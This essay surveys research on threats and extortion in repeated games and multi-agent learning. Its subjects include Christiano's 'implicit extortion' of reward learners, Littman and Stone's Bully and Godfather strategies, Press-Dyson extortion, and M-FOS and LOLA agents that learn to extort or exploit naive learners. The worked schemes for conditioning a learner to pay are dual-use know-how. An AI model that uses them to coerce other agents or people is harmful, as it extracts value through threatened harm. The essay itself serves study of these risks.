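In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one monopolist repeatedly meets one entrant, and each is unsure whether the other is strong. A strong entrant prefers to enter even if the monopolist fights. The equivalent in the threat game is a stubborn target, which would rather suffer the harm than pay. An ordinary target can now imitate a stubborn one while a weak threatener imitates a strong one.

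Kreps and Wilson compare the result to the game of Chicken. Each side keeps daring the other to go one more round, even when it is almost certain at the outset that both will lose in the short run. An ordinary player eventually gives up, but neither side knows when the other will.

They solved a version in which time runs continuously. A player keeps fighting only if the chance that the other will soon give up makes up for what the player loses by continuing. With Clifton's payoffs and ten rounds' worth of time left, a weak threatener keeps fighting only if the target gives up at a rate of at least about 4 per cent a round, and an ordinary target keeps refusing only if the threatener gives up at a rate of at least about 10 per cent a round. These rates are close to the break-even chances in the endless game at γ = 0.9, where the expected future is also about ten rounds. The required rates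 rise as the end approaches, because there is less left to win.

The players' initial beliefs determine which of them may give in immediately. Let p be the probability that the threatener is strong and q the probability that the target is stubborn. With these payoffs, the two reputations balance when q = p^0.4. If p is 1 per cent, q has to be about 16 per cent. If q is only 5 per cent, the target gives in at the start about two times in three. The target needs the stronger reputation because it loses an extra 5 in each round it resists, in the hope of saving 5 a round later, whereas the threatener risks only 2 to gain the same amount.

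This kind of fight requires both players to have a stake in their reputations. If a threatener faces a series of targets who each play once, no target has much reason to suffer harm to help the next. Kreps and Wilson found that when all the entrants are alike and each plays only once, the first one nearly always stays out if it is weak. An experiment that pairs the same two agents throughout might therefore produce more executed threats than one that changes the target every round. Targets that are copies of one policy could be an exception if training pools their rewards, since an early refusal would then benefit all of them.

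### Why the folk theorem doesn't predict an outcome

In infinitely repeated games, threats can be credible even when the players know each other's types, but these games have far too many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, roughly, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself.

In the threat game, the target can always limit its loss to 5 a round by paying, and the threatener can always get 0 by making no threats. The folk theorem therefore applies to every achievable pair of average payoffs in which the target gets more than −5 and the threatener gets more than 0.

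The two extremes are also equilibria. In the peaceful one, the threatener makes no threats and the target would refuse any. In the other, the target pays in every round. This second equilibrium is subgame perfect when γ is at least 2/7, provided that the threatener harms the target after a refusal and payments then resume, and that a threatener that backs down is never paid again.

Some equilibria between these extremes are wasteful. Suppose the players follow a fixed schedule in which the target pays in 40 per cent of rounds, refuses and suffers the harm in 10 per cent, and faces no threat in the rest. The target averages −3 a round and the threatener 1.8. If the target departs from the schedule, the players switch to the equilibrium in which the target always pays and gets −5 a round. If the threatener departs, they switch to the peaceful equilibrium, in which the threatener gets 0. Players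 who are patient enough would stick to the schedule, even though both would do better if they replaced the rounds of harm with rounds without a threat.

The folk theorem thus permits equilibria with peace, steady extortion or permanent intermittent harm, and gives no basis for choosing among them. Kreps and Wilson say this multiplicity of equilibria plagues work on endless games, and suggest that their models of fighting may show how players settle on one.

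The folk theorem identifies pairs of strategies that neither player would want to leave, but it doesn't describe how learning agents that begin without strategies would find such a pair. Learning agents might also be unable to follow some of these strategies. For instance, an agent that cannot observe earlier rounds cannot use the fact that a threatener once backed down as a reason to stop paying. Strategies that support an equilibrium also don't necessarily do well against a variety of opponents. Clifton notes that permanent punishment after a single defection performs poorly in empirical comparisons of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

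### Threats between people

People sometimes carry out costly threats even when they have no reputation to protect. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), an unfinished draft, studies this in an experiment with 294 participants. Player 1 chooses whether to share or to grab. In one version, sharing gives player 1 $7 and player 2 $13. Grabbing gives them $17 and $3, unless player 2 punishes, which leaves both with nothing. Player 2 is the potential threatener and demands that player 1 share. A player 2 who cared only about money would never give up $3 to punish a grab.

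Participants played 20 rounds with randomly drawn partners, so punishing someone was not a way to influence future dealings with that person. The payoffs varied between rounds. In half the rounds, player 1 had a second chance to share before player 2 could punish. In half of the 16 sessions, player 2 could send player 1 a written message.

Allowing messages made player 1 share more often, in 58 per cent of games rather than 41 per cent. About half the messages contained threats. In the shorter game, player 1 shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When player 1 grabbed instead, player 2 punished 43 per cent of the time after making a threat and 18 per cent after sending another kind of message. The pattern was similar in the longer game.

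The effect of allowing messages is fairly secure, because it comes from comparing sessions with and without them. The comparison between threats and other messages is less secure, because participants chose whether to threaten. Those who sent more threats also reported being more willing to punish unfair offers, so they may have been more likely to punish regardless of what they wrote. Overall, player 2 punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not the session allowed messages, but this rate covers only the games in which player 1 grabbed. Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked every player 2 how likely they were to punish, and in the shorter game the average answer was 38 per cent without messages and 45 per cent with them.

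The researchers explain these results through anger. In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between the payoff they expected and the best they can still get. Someone who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Punishing costs this player $3 and takes $17 from the other, so it is worthwhile if

θ × 10 × 17 > 3,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes the player want to hurt the other. Any θ above about 0.018 is enough. If player 2 thinks that player 1 believes a threat, player 2 expects player 1 to share and is more frustrated by a grab. The threat thus helps to create the motive for carrying it out. Self-reported anger gives this account some support, but players who mostly sent threats reported only slightly more anger than the others.

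Even when angry, people punished less often when it cost them more. In the shorter game without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when punishing cost $1 and only 8 per cent when it cost $5. Threats also seem to have frightened people more than they should have. In the shorter game with messages, player 1 put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average, while player 2 reported 45 per cent. With payoffs of $7 for sharing and $17 for an unpunished grab, grabbing earns more on average unless the chance of punishment exceeds 59 per cent. The 43 per cent rate after threats combines several sets of payoffs, but it suggests that many people gave in when refusing would have earned them more.

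These results suggest that the small doubt that Kreps and Wilson assume is realistic for people, since someone facing a stranger has good reason to think the stranger might punish at a loss. The experiment doesn't show how people build reputations for carrying out threats, because participants kept changing partners.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to trained agents. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs has no equivalent of θ unless its designers or some other part of its training supply one, so the experiment gives no reason to expect it to carry out threats in anger. Agents trained to imitate people might punish similarly, but that would need separate testing. The participants were also told the rules and could imagine being punished before it happened. An agent that learns by trial and error may come to pay because refusing has usually gone badly, without forming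 any view of whether the threatener is strong or weak.

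## Why do simple learners give in to extortion?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *implicit extortion* that agents which learn from their rewards are particularly vulnerable to unannounced threats. A manipulator punishes the target until it learns to do what the manipulator wants, which might be to make a payment, leak information or buy a product.

In Christiano's simplest example, the threatener asks for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would recognise this as extortion, but a learning algorithm might learn only that paying leads to better outcomes. Other cases could fool a person too. Suppose someone runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may conclude that customers dislike change and stop changing the product. A policy of refusing extortionists wouldn't help, because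 the company doesn't know that anyone is extorting it.

### What the scheme earns

Christiano supposes that each attack costs the target $150 and the threatener $500. Paying the threatener costs the target $100, so it is $50 better off paying than refusing. Once it has learned this, it refuses only when it explores, which he assumes happens in one round out of ten. Over ten rounds the threatener collects $900 in payments and spends $500 on a single attack, for a profit of $400, while the target loses $1,050. The threatener profits even though an attack costs it more than three times what it costs the target.

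If the target refuses in a share ε of rounds, the threatener's average profit per round is

100(1 − ε) − 500ε = 100 − 600ε,

so the scheme breaks even when the target refuses one round in six. Many learning agents would refuse less often than Christiano assumes. An agent that chooses at random between paying and refusing in a tenth of rounds refuses in only a twentieth of them, and the threatener then makes $700 over ten rounds.

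More generally, Christiano says that the threatener can profit whenever the product of two ratios, payment efficiency and destructive efficiency, is greater than ε. Payment efficiency is the threatener's gain from compliance divided by the target's loss from it, which is 1 for a cash payment. Destructive efficiency is the harm to the target divided by the threatener's loss from inflicting it, here 150/500, or 0.3.

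This is an approximation, and it assumes that the threatener gets as much as it can out of each attack. To make paying the better choice, the threatener only has to make refusing cost more than $100 on average, so it can attack after slightly more than two refusals in three. Each refusal then costs it about $333, and it profits if 100(1 − ε) is greater than 333ε, which is the same as

0.3 > ε/(1 − ε).

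The left side is Christiano's product, and the right side is close to ε when ε is small. The exact limit is a refusal rate of about 23 per cent, whereas his rule gives 30. The threatener could reach the same limit by attacking after every refusal and raising its demand to just under $150. But near the limit, the target gains almost nothing by paying and would probably be slow to learn to pay.

Christiano thinks that destructive efficiency is often greater than 1 in practice, and that this makes extortion possible whatever ε is. That is too strong, since a product of exactly 1 allows a profit only if the target refuses less than half the time. But the correction matters little for trained agents, because an agent making important decisions can't act randomly very often. A target could make this scheme unprofitable by refusing a quarter of the time, which would cost it an extra $12.50 a round.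 But training discourages refusal, because each refusal lowers the target's reward.

### Getting the target to start paying

These figures describe a target that already complies. Before then, the threatener may have to attack in almost every round. For illustration, suppose that the target keeps an estimate of what each action brings and moves it a tenth of the way towards the result each time it takes that action. It correctly expects to lose $100 by paying and at first expects to lose nothing by refusing. After n attacks, its estimate for refusing is

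−150(1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which falls below −100 at the eleventh attack. By then the threatener has spent $5,500, and at $40 a round it needs another 138 rounds to recover the money.

Christiano acknowledges that this early phase may be a major hurdle, but suggests that the threatener could begin with rewards, for example by giving the target $20 whenever the target sends $10. Each exchange costs the threatener $10, so rewarding 50 payments costs as much as one attack. Once the target notices that paying works well, the threatener lowers the reward towards $10. When the target pays consistently, the threatener starts punishing refusals and phases out the rewards.

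The switch from rewards to punishments works because the target responds only to how much better paying is than refusing, whether paying brings a reward or avoids a punishment. By this stage the target rarely refuses, so punishing refusals barely lowers the threatener's payoff. But rarely refusing also makes the target slow to learn how bad refusing has become. If the threatener withdrew the rewards too quickly, the target would stop paying before it had learned about the punishments.

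Some theoretical work suggests that other algorithms share this weakness. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking its best single action. A no-regret algorithm makes regret per round negligible in the long run. If the threatener attacks after every refusal, the best single action is to pay, and each refusal adds $50 to the target's regret. A no-regret learner must therefore refuse in a smaller and smaller share of rounds, eventually fewer than one in six.

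*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can earn close to its Stackelberg value in each round. This is the most the player could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond, and in Christiano's example it is $100. The player can't do better if the learner has only two actions, but with three or more it sometimes can, provided that the learner favours whichever action has brought the most so far. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that the player's actions change the learner's accumulated experience, so it can be profitable to create situations that a fixed commitment would never produce. Christiano's switch from rewards to punishments also relies on the learner's accumulated experience.

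Low regret is a poor standard for a target of extortion, because regret is calculated as if the threatener would behave the same way whatever the target did. A target that always refused would cost the threatener $500 a day, and the threatener would probably stop.

### Why planning doesn't protect the target

Some agents learn a model of how the world responds to their actions and use it to plan. Christiano argues that they are just as vulnerable as agents that only repeat actions that have been rewarded. The model would correctly predict that something bad happens when the agent refuses, so the agent would plan to pay.

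Christiano thinks the weakness affects anything that learns cause and effect by experiment and acts on the results without understanding the mechanism. An organisation does this when it drops a practice because it has always worked out badly, though nobody knows why. People do it too. He imagines a social network that subtly punishes users for not visiting often enough, for example by changing how much social feedback they get. Giving up this kind of learning would be a serious competitive disadvantage, because we can learn about many processes only by experiment. He concludes that everyone has to live with some risk of implicit extortion.

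The target's model leaves out why the threatener attacks, which is that it expects the target to learn to pay. It would have no reason to attack a target that would never learn to. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best consequences, generally favours paying an extortionist who is committed to the threat. Updateless decision theory instead recommends the policy that would have been best to have from the start, which is typically to refuse, because extortionists threaten agents that pay. But an agent can apply this reasoning only if it knows that it faces a threat, and implicit extortion may look like an ordinary fact about the world.

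*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that makes the difficulty more precise. When rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, agents that learn the value of each action can settle on a policy only if it is ratifiable, which means that its actions are still the best available given that the agent follows it.

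Refusing threats can fail this test. Suppose threateners can read a target's policy, and they make a demand every round if the policy is to pay but only one round in twenty if it is to refuse. With Christiano's figures, a target that refuses loses an average of $7.50 a round and one that pays loses $100, so refusing is much better overall. But in the rounds when a demand arrives, refusing costs $150 and paying costs $100. An agent that learns from those rounds will move away from refusing.

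Threateners who can't read the target's policy have to infer it from the target's past behaviour. Paying today then causes more demands later, so even causal decision theory can recommend refusing. To learn to refuse, the agent has to solve a credit assignment problem, which means working out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward or loss. Christiano thinks this is basically impossible for a reinforcement learner in this setting, because the agent changes its policy before the bad effects of paying appear.

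Discounting makes this worse. At γ = 0.9, a loss of $1 million a hundred rounds from now counts for about $27 today, which is less than the $50 that the agent saves by paying. More patience would not be enough either. Unlike a player who understands reputation, the agent can discover that steady refusal ends the demands only by refusing steadily. If the threatener gives up after ten refusals in a row, and the agent refuses at random one time in ten, the chance that it refuses throughout any particular stretch of ten rounds is one in ten billion.

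### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone tested how simple learners respond to threats and stubbornness in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001). They were interested in US radio spectrum auctions, where bidders are not allowed to negotiate but can retaliate in one market against a rival who competes with them in another. They used the term "followers" for agents that adapt to an opponent and "leaders" for strategies that exploit this adaptation.

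The followers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run values for actions and usually picks the action with the highest value. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and chose a random action in a tenth of rounds. There were two versions, Q0, which had no memory of previous rounds, and Q1, which had a memory of its own previous action.

The leaders were programs that did not learn. Bully computes the follower's best response to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff given those responses. Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. It plays its action from the pair if the follower played the other one in the previous round. Otherwise, it plays the action that holds the follower to the payoff it could guarantee itself.

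The researchers used four games in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The games differ in what happens when only one cooperates. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the table gives averages over the last 5,000 rounds across 100 repetitions. The last three columns show the leader's payoff.

| Game | Lone cooperator, lone defector | Q1 against Q1 | Bully against Q1 | Godfather against Q1 | Godfather against Q0 |
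|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2, 0 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Assurance | 0, 2 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 1.39 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 | 1.38 |
| Chicken | 1.5, 3.5 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two Q1 learners mostly defect and get about 1.2 each. Against a Q1 learner, Godfather's threat to answer defection with defection raises its own payoff to 2.95. The learner cooperates except when it explores, so its payoff also works out at about 2.95. Both players therefore do much better under the threat than two learners do against each other.

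Bully does best in Chicken, where it always defects and the learner gives way. Bully gets 3.37 and the learner about 1.48, roughly half of what two Q1 learners averaged. Bully gains entirely at the learner's expense. It makes no threat in the strict sense, because it defects whatever the learner does. In Clifton's version of Chicken, by contrast, defecting stands for a commitment to carry out a threat. But stubbornness isn't always exploitative. In Assurance, where each player wants to match the other, Bully always cooperates and both get nearly 3.

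None of these games includes Christiano's case, in which a conditional threat serves only to extract payment, but Godfather's rule would produce such a threat. Suppose the threatener in his example can attack or hold back each day, and the target can pay or refuse. By refusing, the target can guarantee that it loses no more than $150, the cost of being attacked. If it pays and is left alone, it loses only $100, and the threatener gains $100, which is more than the $0 it can guarantee itself. Both do better than they can guarantee on their own, so Godfather would demand the payment and attack the day after any refusal.

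Godfather's test compares each player's payoff with what that player would get if the other did as much harm as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this baseline is 1, close to what the learners get anyway. In the extortion example, the baseline is the target's payoff under a daily cyberattack, which it would never suffer if the threatener were absent. The same rule can therefore enforce cooperation in one game and extortion in another.

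Godfather punishes a round late, so the follower must connect the punishment with its earlier move. Q1 could do this but Q0 could not, which explains the gap between them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Godfather only sometimes got Q0 to cooperate, and averaged 1.38 against it. In Christiano's example with a one-day delay, refusing saves $100 now and costs $150 tomorrow, so a learner with a memory like Q1's should pay only if its discount factor is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, it should still pay if the attack came three days after the refusal, but not if it came after four. If the attack comes on the same day, even a learner with no memory and no patience learns to pay.

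Some foresight can therefore make a learner easier to threaten. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a similar difference in small language models trained to set prices against a scripted rival. The rival copied the agent's last price, so an agent that undercut it faced a lower price in the next round. Agents trained to value later profits learned to keep prices at the monopoly level, while those trained only on the current round's profit undercut the rival until prices were competitive. The first kind of agent had learned to give in to punishment but not to punish, since neither of two copies playing each other responded to a price cut.

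That result held in all three training runs of one model, but in two runs with other small models, the trained agents did not keep prices high when paired with copies of themselves. The threat also benefited both sellers at their customers' expense, so the experiment is closer to Godfather in the Prisoner's Dilemma than to extortion.

Littman and Stone point out that an agent could benefit from convincing a leader that it is too limited to notice the effects of its own actions, and so not worth threatening. Their leaders also do well only against followers, and two Bullies playing Chicken would both defect and get 1 each. Because the leaders' programs fixed their responses in advance, the experiments show how learners react to credible threats, but not whether an agent would learn to make threats or carry them out.

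### Who would do the extorting?

A commenter on *implicit extortion* argued that extorting someone in this way takes about as much long-term thinking as resisting it, because the threatener accepts losses now for later payments. If reinforcement learners can't handle long-term consequences, it is unclear who would extort them.

Christiano replied that the threateners could be people, AI systems trained to imitate people, or reinforcement learners whose reward encourages extortion, such as agents trained to win the approval of an overseer who endorses it. He illustrates the gap in foresight with evolution, which learns by trial and error and has no defence against extortion, though few agents can plan over enough generations to exploit this. People sometimes do so with bacteria. When some become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another, which in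 effect punishes the population for developing resistance.

Later experiments also weaken the objection. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents learned to extort a naive learner when they were trained on their total reward over that learner's whole course of learning. A threatener can therefore acquire the longer horizon through training.

Another commenter thought the underlying problem was that basic reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish agents from the rest of the environment, so it treats a water balloon thrown by a child like rain from a cloud. Christiano saw no reason to give agents special status, since they are made of atoms like everything else. He blamed bad decision theory, lack of foresight, and failure to recognise consequences that the algorithm would otherwise respond to properly. The commenter answered that people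 find concepts such as "agent" and "extortion" very useful, and that the decision theory that would make them unnecessary may never be practical outside toy problems.

The commenter seems to be right about the engineering. When a third participant compared extortion to being forced to carry an umbrella, Christiano replied that people make threats because they expect a response, whereas rain doesn't depend on whether anyone has an umbrella. To use this difference, a target would have to identify the parts of its environment that respond to its policy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) similarly suggests that a learner could in principle escape extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if it knew that its opponent can change policy, and punished the opponent for extorting it.

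The participant who gave the umbrella example also objected that a real target can do more than pay or wait to be hurt. It might move away, make a counteroffer or try to deter the threatener. This is a fair criticism of the two-action example, although a naive learner would have to discover these options through the same trial and error.

Designers could also build in resistance to extortion. Christiano notes that vindictiveness helps people withstand extortion, and that changing the reward function could give a reinforcement learner the same tendency. In his example, a bonus of more than $50 for refusing an extortionist would make refusal the better choice, even in the short run. But designers would need to detect extortion to award the bonus, and detection is hardest when nobody has announced a threat. One commenter suggested testing such defences in simple grid worlds.

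### How much it matters

Christiano sees implicit extortion as one more kind of conflict that uses up resources, not as a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Any agent can engage in it, so it doesn't seem to shift influence towards particular agents the way a failure to align AI systems with human values would. He also prefers a definition of alignment under which an aligned system can still be extorted, just as it can lose at chess.

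The commenter who had asked about long-term thinking objected that if the only methods for building aligned AI produce systems with short horizons, while unaligned systems can plan further ahead, extortion might shift influence towards the unaligned ones. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but his best guess was that the effect would be positive, because reinforcement learners are relatively hard to align and extortion puts them at a disadvantage. He offered to weaken his earlier claim that the problem should "wash out in the long run" to say that it doesn't seem to have a big effect. He was more concerned that extra conflict would make it harder to solve problems such as alignment.

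*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats threats as a more serious concern, classing them among the ways agents could deliberately cause suffering on a vast scale. The two assessments partly address different questions. Christiano's argument concerns which agents gain influence, and it would hold even if threateners carried out many of their threats. In his example, a target that has fully learned to pay still refuses when it explores, so it is attacked about every tenth day for as long as the scheme continues.

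## Do learning agents discover extortion on their own?

Littman and Stone wrote their leaders' strategies by hand, but an agent that learned to extort would have to find such a strategy itself. Most research on whether this happens uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because theorists already know how to extort successfully in that game. William Press and Freeman Dyson described an extortion strategy for it in 2012.

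### The strategy Press and Dyson found

Press and Dyson studied memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a first move, which hardly matters in a long game, and a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts their proof that either player can use such a strategy to enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof.

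A zero-determinant strategy is extortionate if the relation favours the player who enforces it. Let s be the extorter's average payoff, t the opponent's, and P what each gets when both defect. The extorter enforces

s − P = χ(t − P),

where χ is greater than 1. The extorter's surplus over mutual defection is then always χ times the opponent's. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes the same thing as a rate: each time the opponent's long-term payoff goes up by one unit, the extorter's goes up by χ.

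According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, the most common payoffs in this literature are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. With these payoffs and χ = 3, an extorter can use the following probabilities.

| Last round | Payoffs (extorter, opponent) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
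|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Each entry is 1/26 of the entry beside it in the last column. The extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the fourth column averages zero over a long game. The last column therefore averages zero too, so the extorter's average surplus is three times the opponent's. The opponent's strategy affects how often each row occurs, but it can't change either column's average.

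An opponent that always cooperates gets 21/11 (about 1.91) a round. The extorter cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and gets 41/11 (about 3.73). If the opponent instead cooperates at random half the time, it gets about 1.52 and the extorter about 2.56. If it always defects, both soon get 1, because the extorter never cooperates after mutual defection. So the opponent does better the more it cooperates, even though the extorter gains three times as much from each improvement. An opponent that learns from its own payoffs should drift towards full cooperation, much as Christiano's naive target learns to pay.

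At χ = 10, however, a fully cooperative opponent gets only about 1.31, while the extorter's payoff rises to about 4.13. The opponent gains so little by cooperating that it would probably be slow to learn to do so.

At χ = 1, the same method can produce tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and enforces equal payoffs. Tit for tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, therefore belongs to the same family as extortion, and a learner could move from one to the other by gradually changing the four probabilities that define its strategy.

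Zero-determinant extortion differs from ordinary extortion in two ways. First, an opponent that complies gets 1.91, more than the 1 it would get under mutual defection, so it is worse off only compared with fair cooperation. Second, the extorter punishes by defecting, which raises its own payoff in that round, whereas the threatener in Clifton's game loses 2 by carrying out its threat. An agent that learns zero-determinant extortion has therefore learned to cooperate conditionally and unfairly, but it hasn't shown that it would accept an immediate loss to harm anyone.

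People do give in to this strategy. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against programs that used either extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate programs earned more when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Only the people were learning, since the experimenters had chosen the programs' strategies in advance.

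### Why naive learners don't find it

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, two naive learners played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Clifton's payoffs, which give each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. They averaged −1.98, which is almost pure mutual defection.

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in the current round, and the partner's cooperation always raises it by 2. Suppose that the partner reacts only to the player's last move, and that cooperating raises the partner's probability of cooperating next by r. Cooperating once then gains the player an expected 2γr from the next round, where γ is the discount factor, so it is worthwhile only if γr is greater than 1/2. A partner with a randomly chosen starting policy has an r of about zero on average, so both players learn to defect more. Once both always defect, r is exactly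 zero, and neither has a reason to start cooperating again.

A naive learner has no reason to become an extorter either. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, extortion earns 3.73 a round against an opponent that always cooperates, while constant defection earns 5. Extortion is worth more only because a learning opponent would stop cooperating with a constant defector, and a naive learner ignores this effect.

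### Adding the opponent's learning to the problem

Opponent shaping puts this effect back in. Write φ for a player's policy, ψ for the opponent's, R for the player's expected payoff and α for the size of each learning step. A naive learner changes its policy by

α∇R(φ, ψ),

which is a small step in whichever direction most improves its payoff against the current opponent. LOLA, the method used in the Bach or Stravinsky experiment, changes it by

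α∇R(φ, ψ + Δψ),

where Δψ is the step that the opponent is about to take. Because Δψ depends on φ, a LOLA agent takes into account how its own policy affects what the opponent learns next.

LOLA has three limitations, according to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. A LOLA agent needs access to the opponent's learning algorithm and rewards. It looks only a few learning steps ahead. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

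M-FOS instead treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two policies play, the opponent updates its policy, and M-FOS chooses again. This repeats for 100 steps, and the reward for M-FOS is its total payoff across them. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train M-FOS by trial and error, without a model of how the opponent learns. In the simple matrix games, though, M-FOS receives the opponent's exact policy as input before each choice, which is more information than most real threateners would have.

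The table shows average payoffs per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| First player and second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

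The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees it at least −2. Zero-determinant extortion could not do this, because it leaves the opponent a share of any surplus. M-FOS begins by playing tit for tat until the learner is fairly cooperative, then alternates between a policy resembling extortion and one that simply defects. The learner adjusts only a little at each step, so it never catches up. M-FOS seems to gain by repeatedly exploiting the learner's cooperation rather than by threatening it.

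Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense appeared when the researchers removed this weakness. They trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best response to it. M-FOS could no longer gain by switching policies faster than the opponent could follow, and it averaged −0.71. Across different opposing policies, the two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under zero-determinant extortion. If the opponent cooperated throughout, it would have averaged about −1.58, and M-FOS's gain over mutual defection would have been about three times the opponent's.

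M-FOS discovered this policy itself, since its reward had no term for extortion or Press and Dyson's equations. But the researchers created the conditions that made it profitable by giving M-FOS an opponent that kept adapting, a reward that covered the opponent's whole period of learning, and direct access to the opponent's policy. Both sides were learning, but the naive learner started afresh in each run of 100 steps, while M-FOS improved over many such runs.

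The result also depends on how the researchers trained M-FOS. They used two general-purpose methods, a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO and a genetic algorithm, and reported whichever did better in each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO on the same reward, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA averaged −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

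### When harm is expensive

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, harming the opponent is also profitable, so the researchers' version of Chicken is a better test of whether agents will risk a loss. Its payoffs match Clifton's, except that players who both go straight get −100 each instead of −10.

LOLA agents behaved in a way the researchers call extortionary. After one update against most random policies, a LOLA agent goes straight with high probability, which teaches most learning opponents to swerve. It averaged 0.94 against a naive learner. But two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, so they must have crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds. Each modelled the other as a naive learner that would give way.

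M-FOS also gave way to LOLA at first and got −0.94. It had to start from a random policy, and by the time it could influence LOLA, LOLA was already going straight. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, the result reversed, and M-FOS got 0.5 while LOLA got −1.5. The player that committed first had the advantage, as in Clifton's threat game.

This is strong evidence that learning agents can suffer severe losses by trying to dominate each other. It is weaker evidence that they learn threats, because the researchers suggest that LOLA keeps going straight whether or not its opponent swerves. LOLA resembles Littman and Stone's Bully in this respect, but it learned the behaviour.

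In the Coin Game, two agents move around a three-by-three grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. M-FOS no longer had direct access to its opponent's policy, only to the course of earlier games. It averaged 44.26 points against a PPO learner, which averaged −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other averaged 4.25 each. M-FOS had taught the learner to leave most of M-FOS's coins alone.

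A player alone on the grid could not lose points, so the learner was worse off than it would have been without M-FOS. Harm of this kind is one part of the ordinary definition of extortion. The other part is a threat, and the scores don't show whether M-FOS would have taken fewer of the learner's coins if the learner had behaved differently. Taking the other player's coins is also profitable in itself, so M-FOS could again do harm without accepting a loss.

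### Why extorters may cooperate with each other

When two M-FOS agents played each other, they averaged −1.01, almost exactly the payoff for full cooperation, and most of their final policies were close to tit for tat. This cooperation seems odd for a method that is so good at exploiting learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* offers an explanation, based on the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 added to every payoff.

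A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if it began by always defecting. When two such extorters then learned against each other, both became cooperative.

The enforced relation helps to explain this. If both players enforce a multiple of 3 with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1. But each player also faces an extorter, and the only way to do better against an extorter is to cooperate more. If neither can quickly change the other's policy, both learn to cooperate more, and so become less extortionate.

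This explanation requires each agent to have learned extortion first. A group trained with only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. An agent in this group can't watch anyone learn, so it never discovers that its own behaviour could make a partner more cooperative. The group escaped mutual defection when naive learners were added. Playing against naive learners moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

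M-FOS was also trained against a planned sequence of opponents. It was first paired only with naive learners, which were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. "Model-Free Opponent Shaping" predicted that, without this schedule, training would be unstable and depend heavily on the starting policies. The M-FOS agents therefore learned to cooperate with each other, but the order in which they met their opponents was chosen for them.

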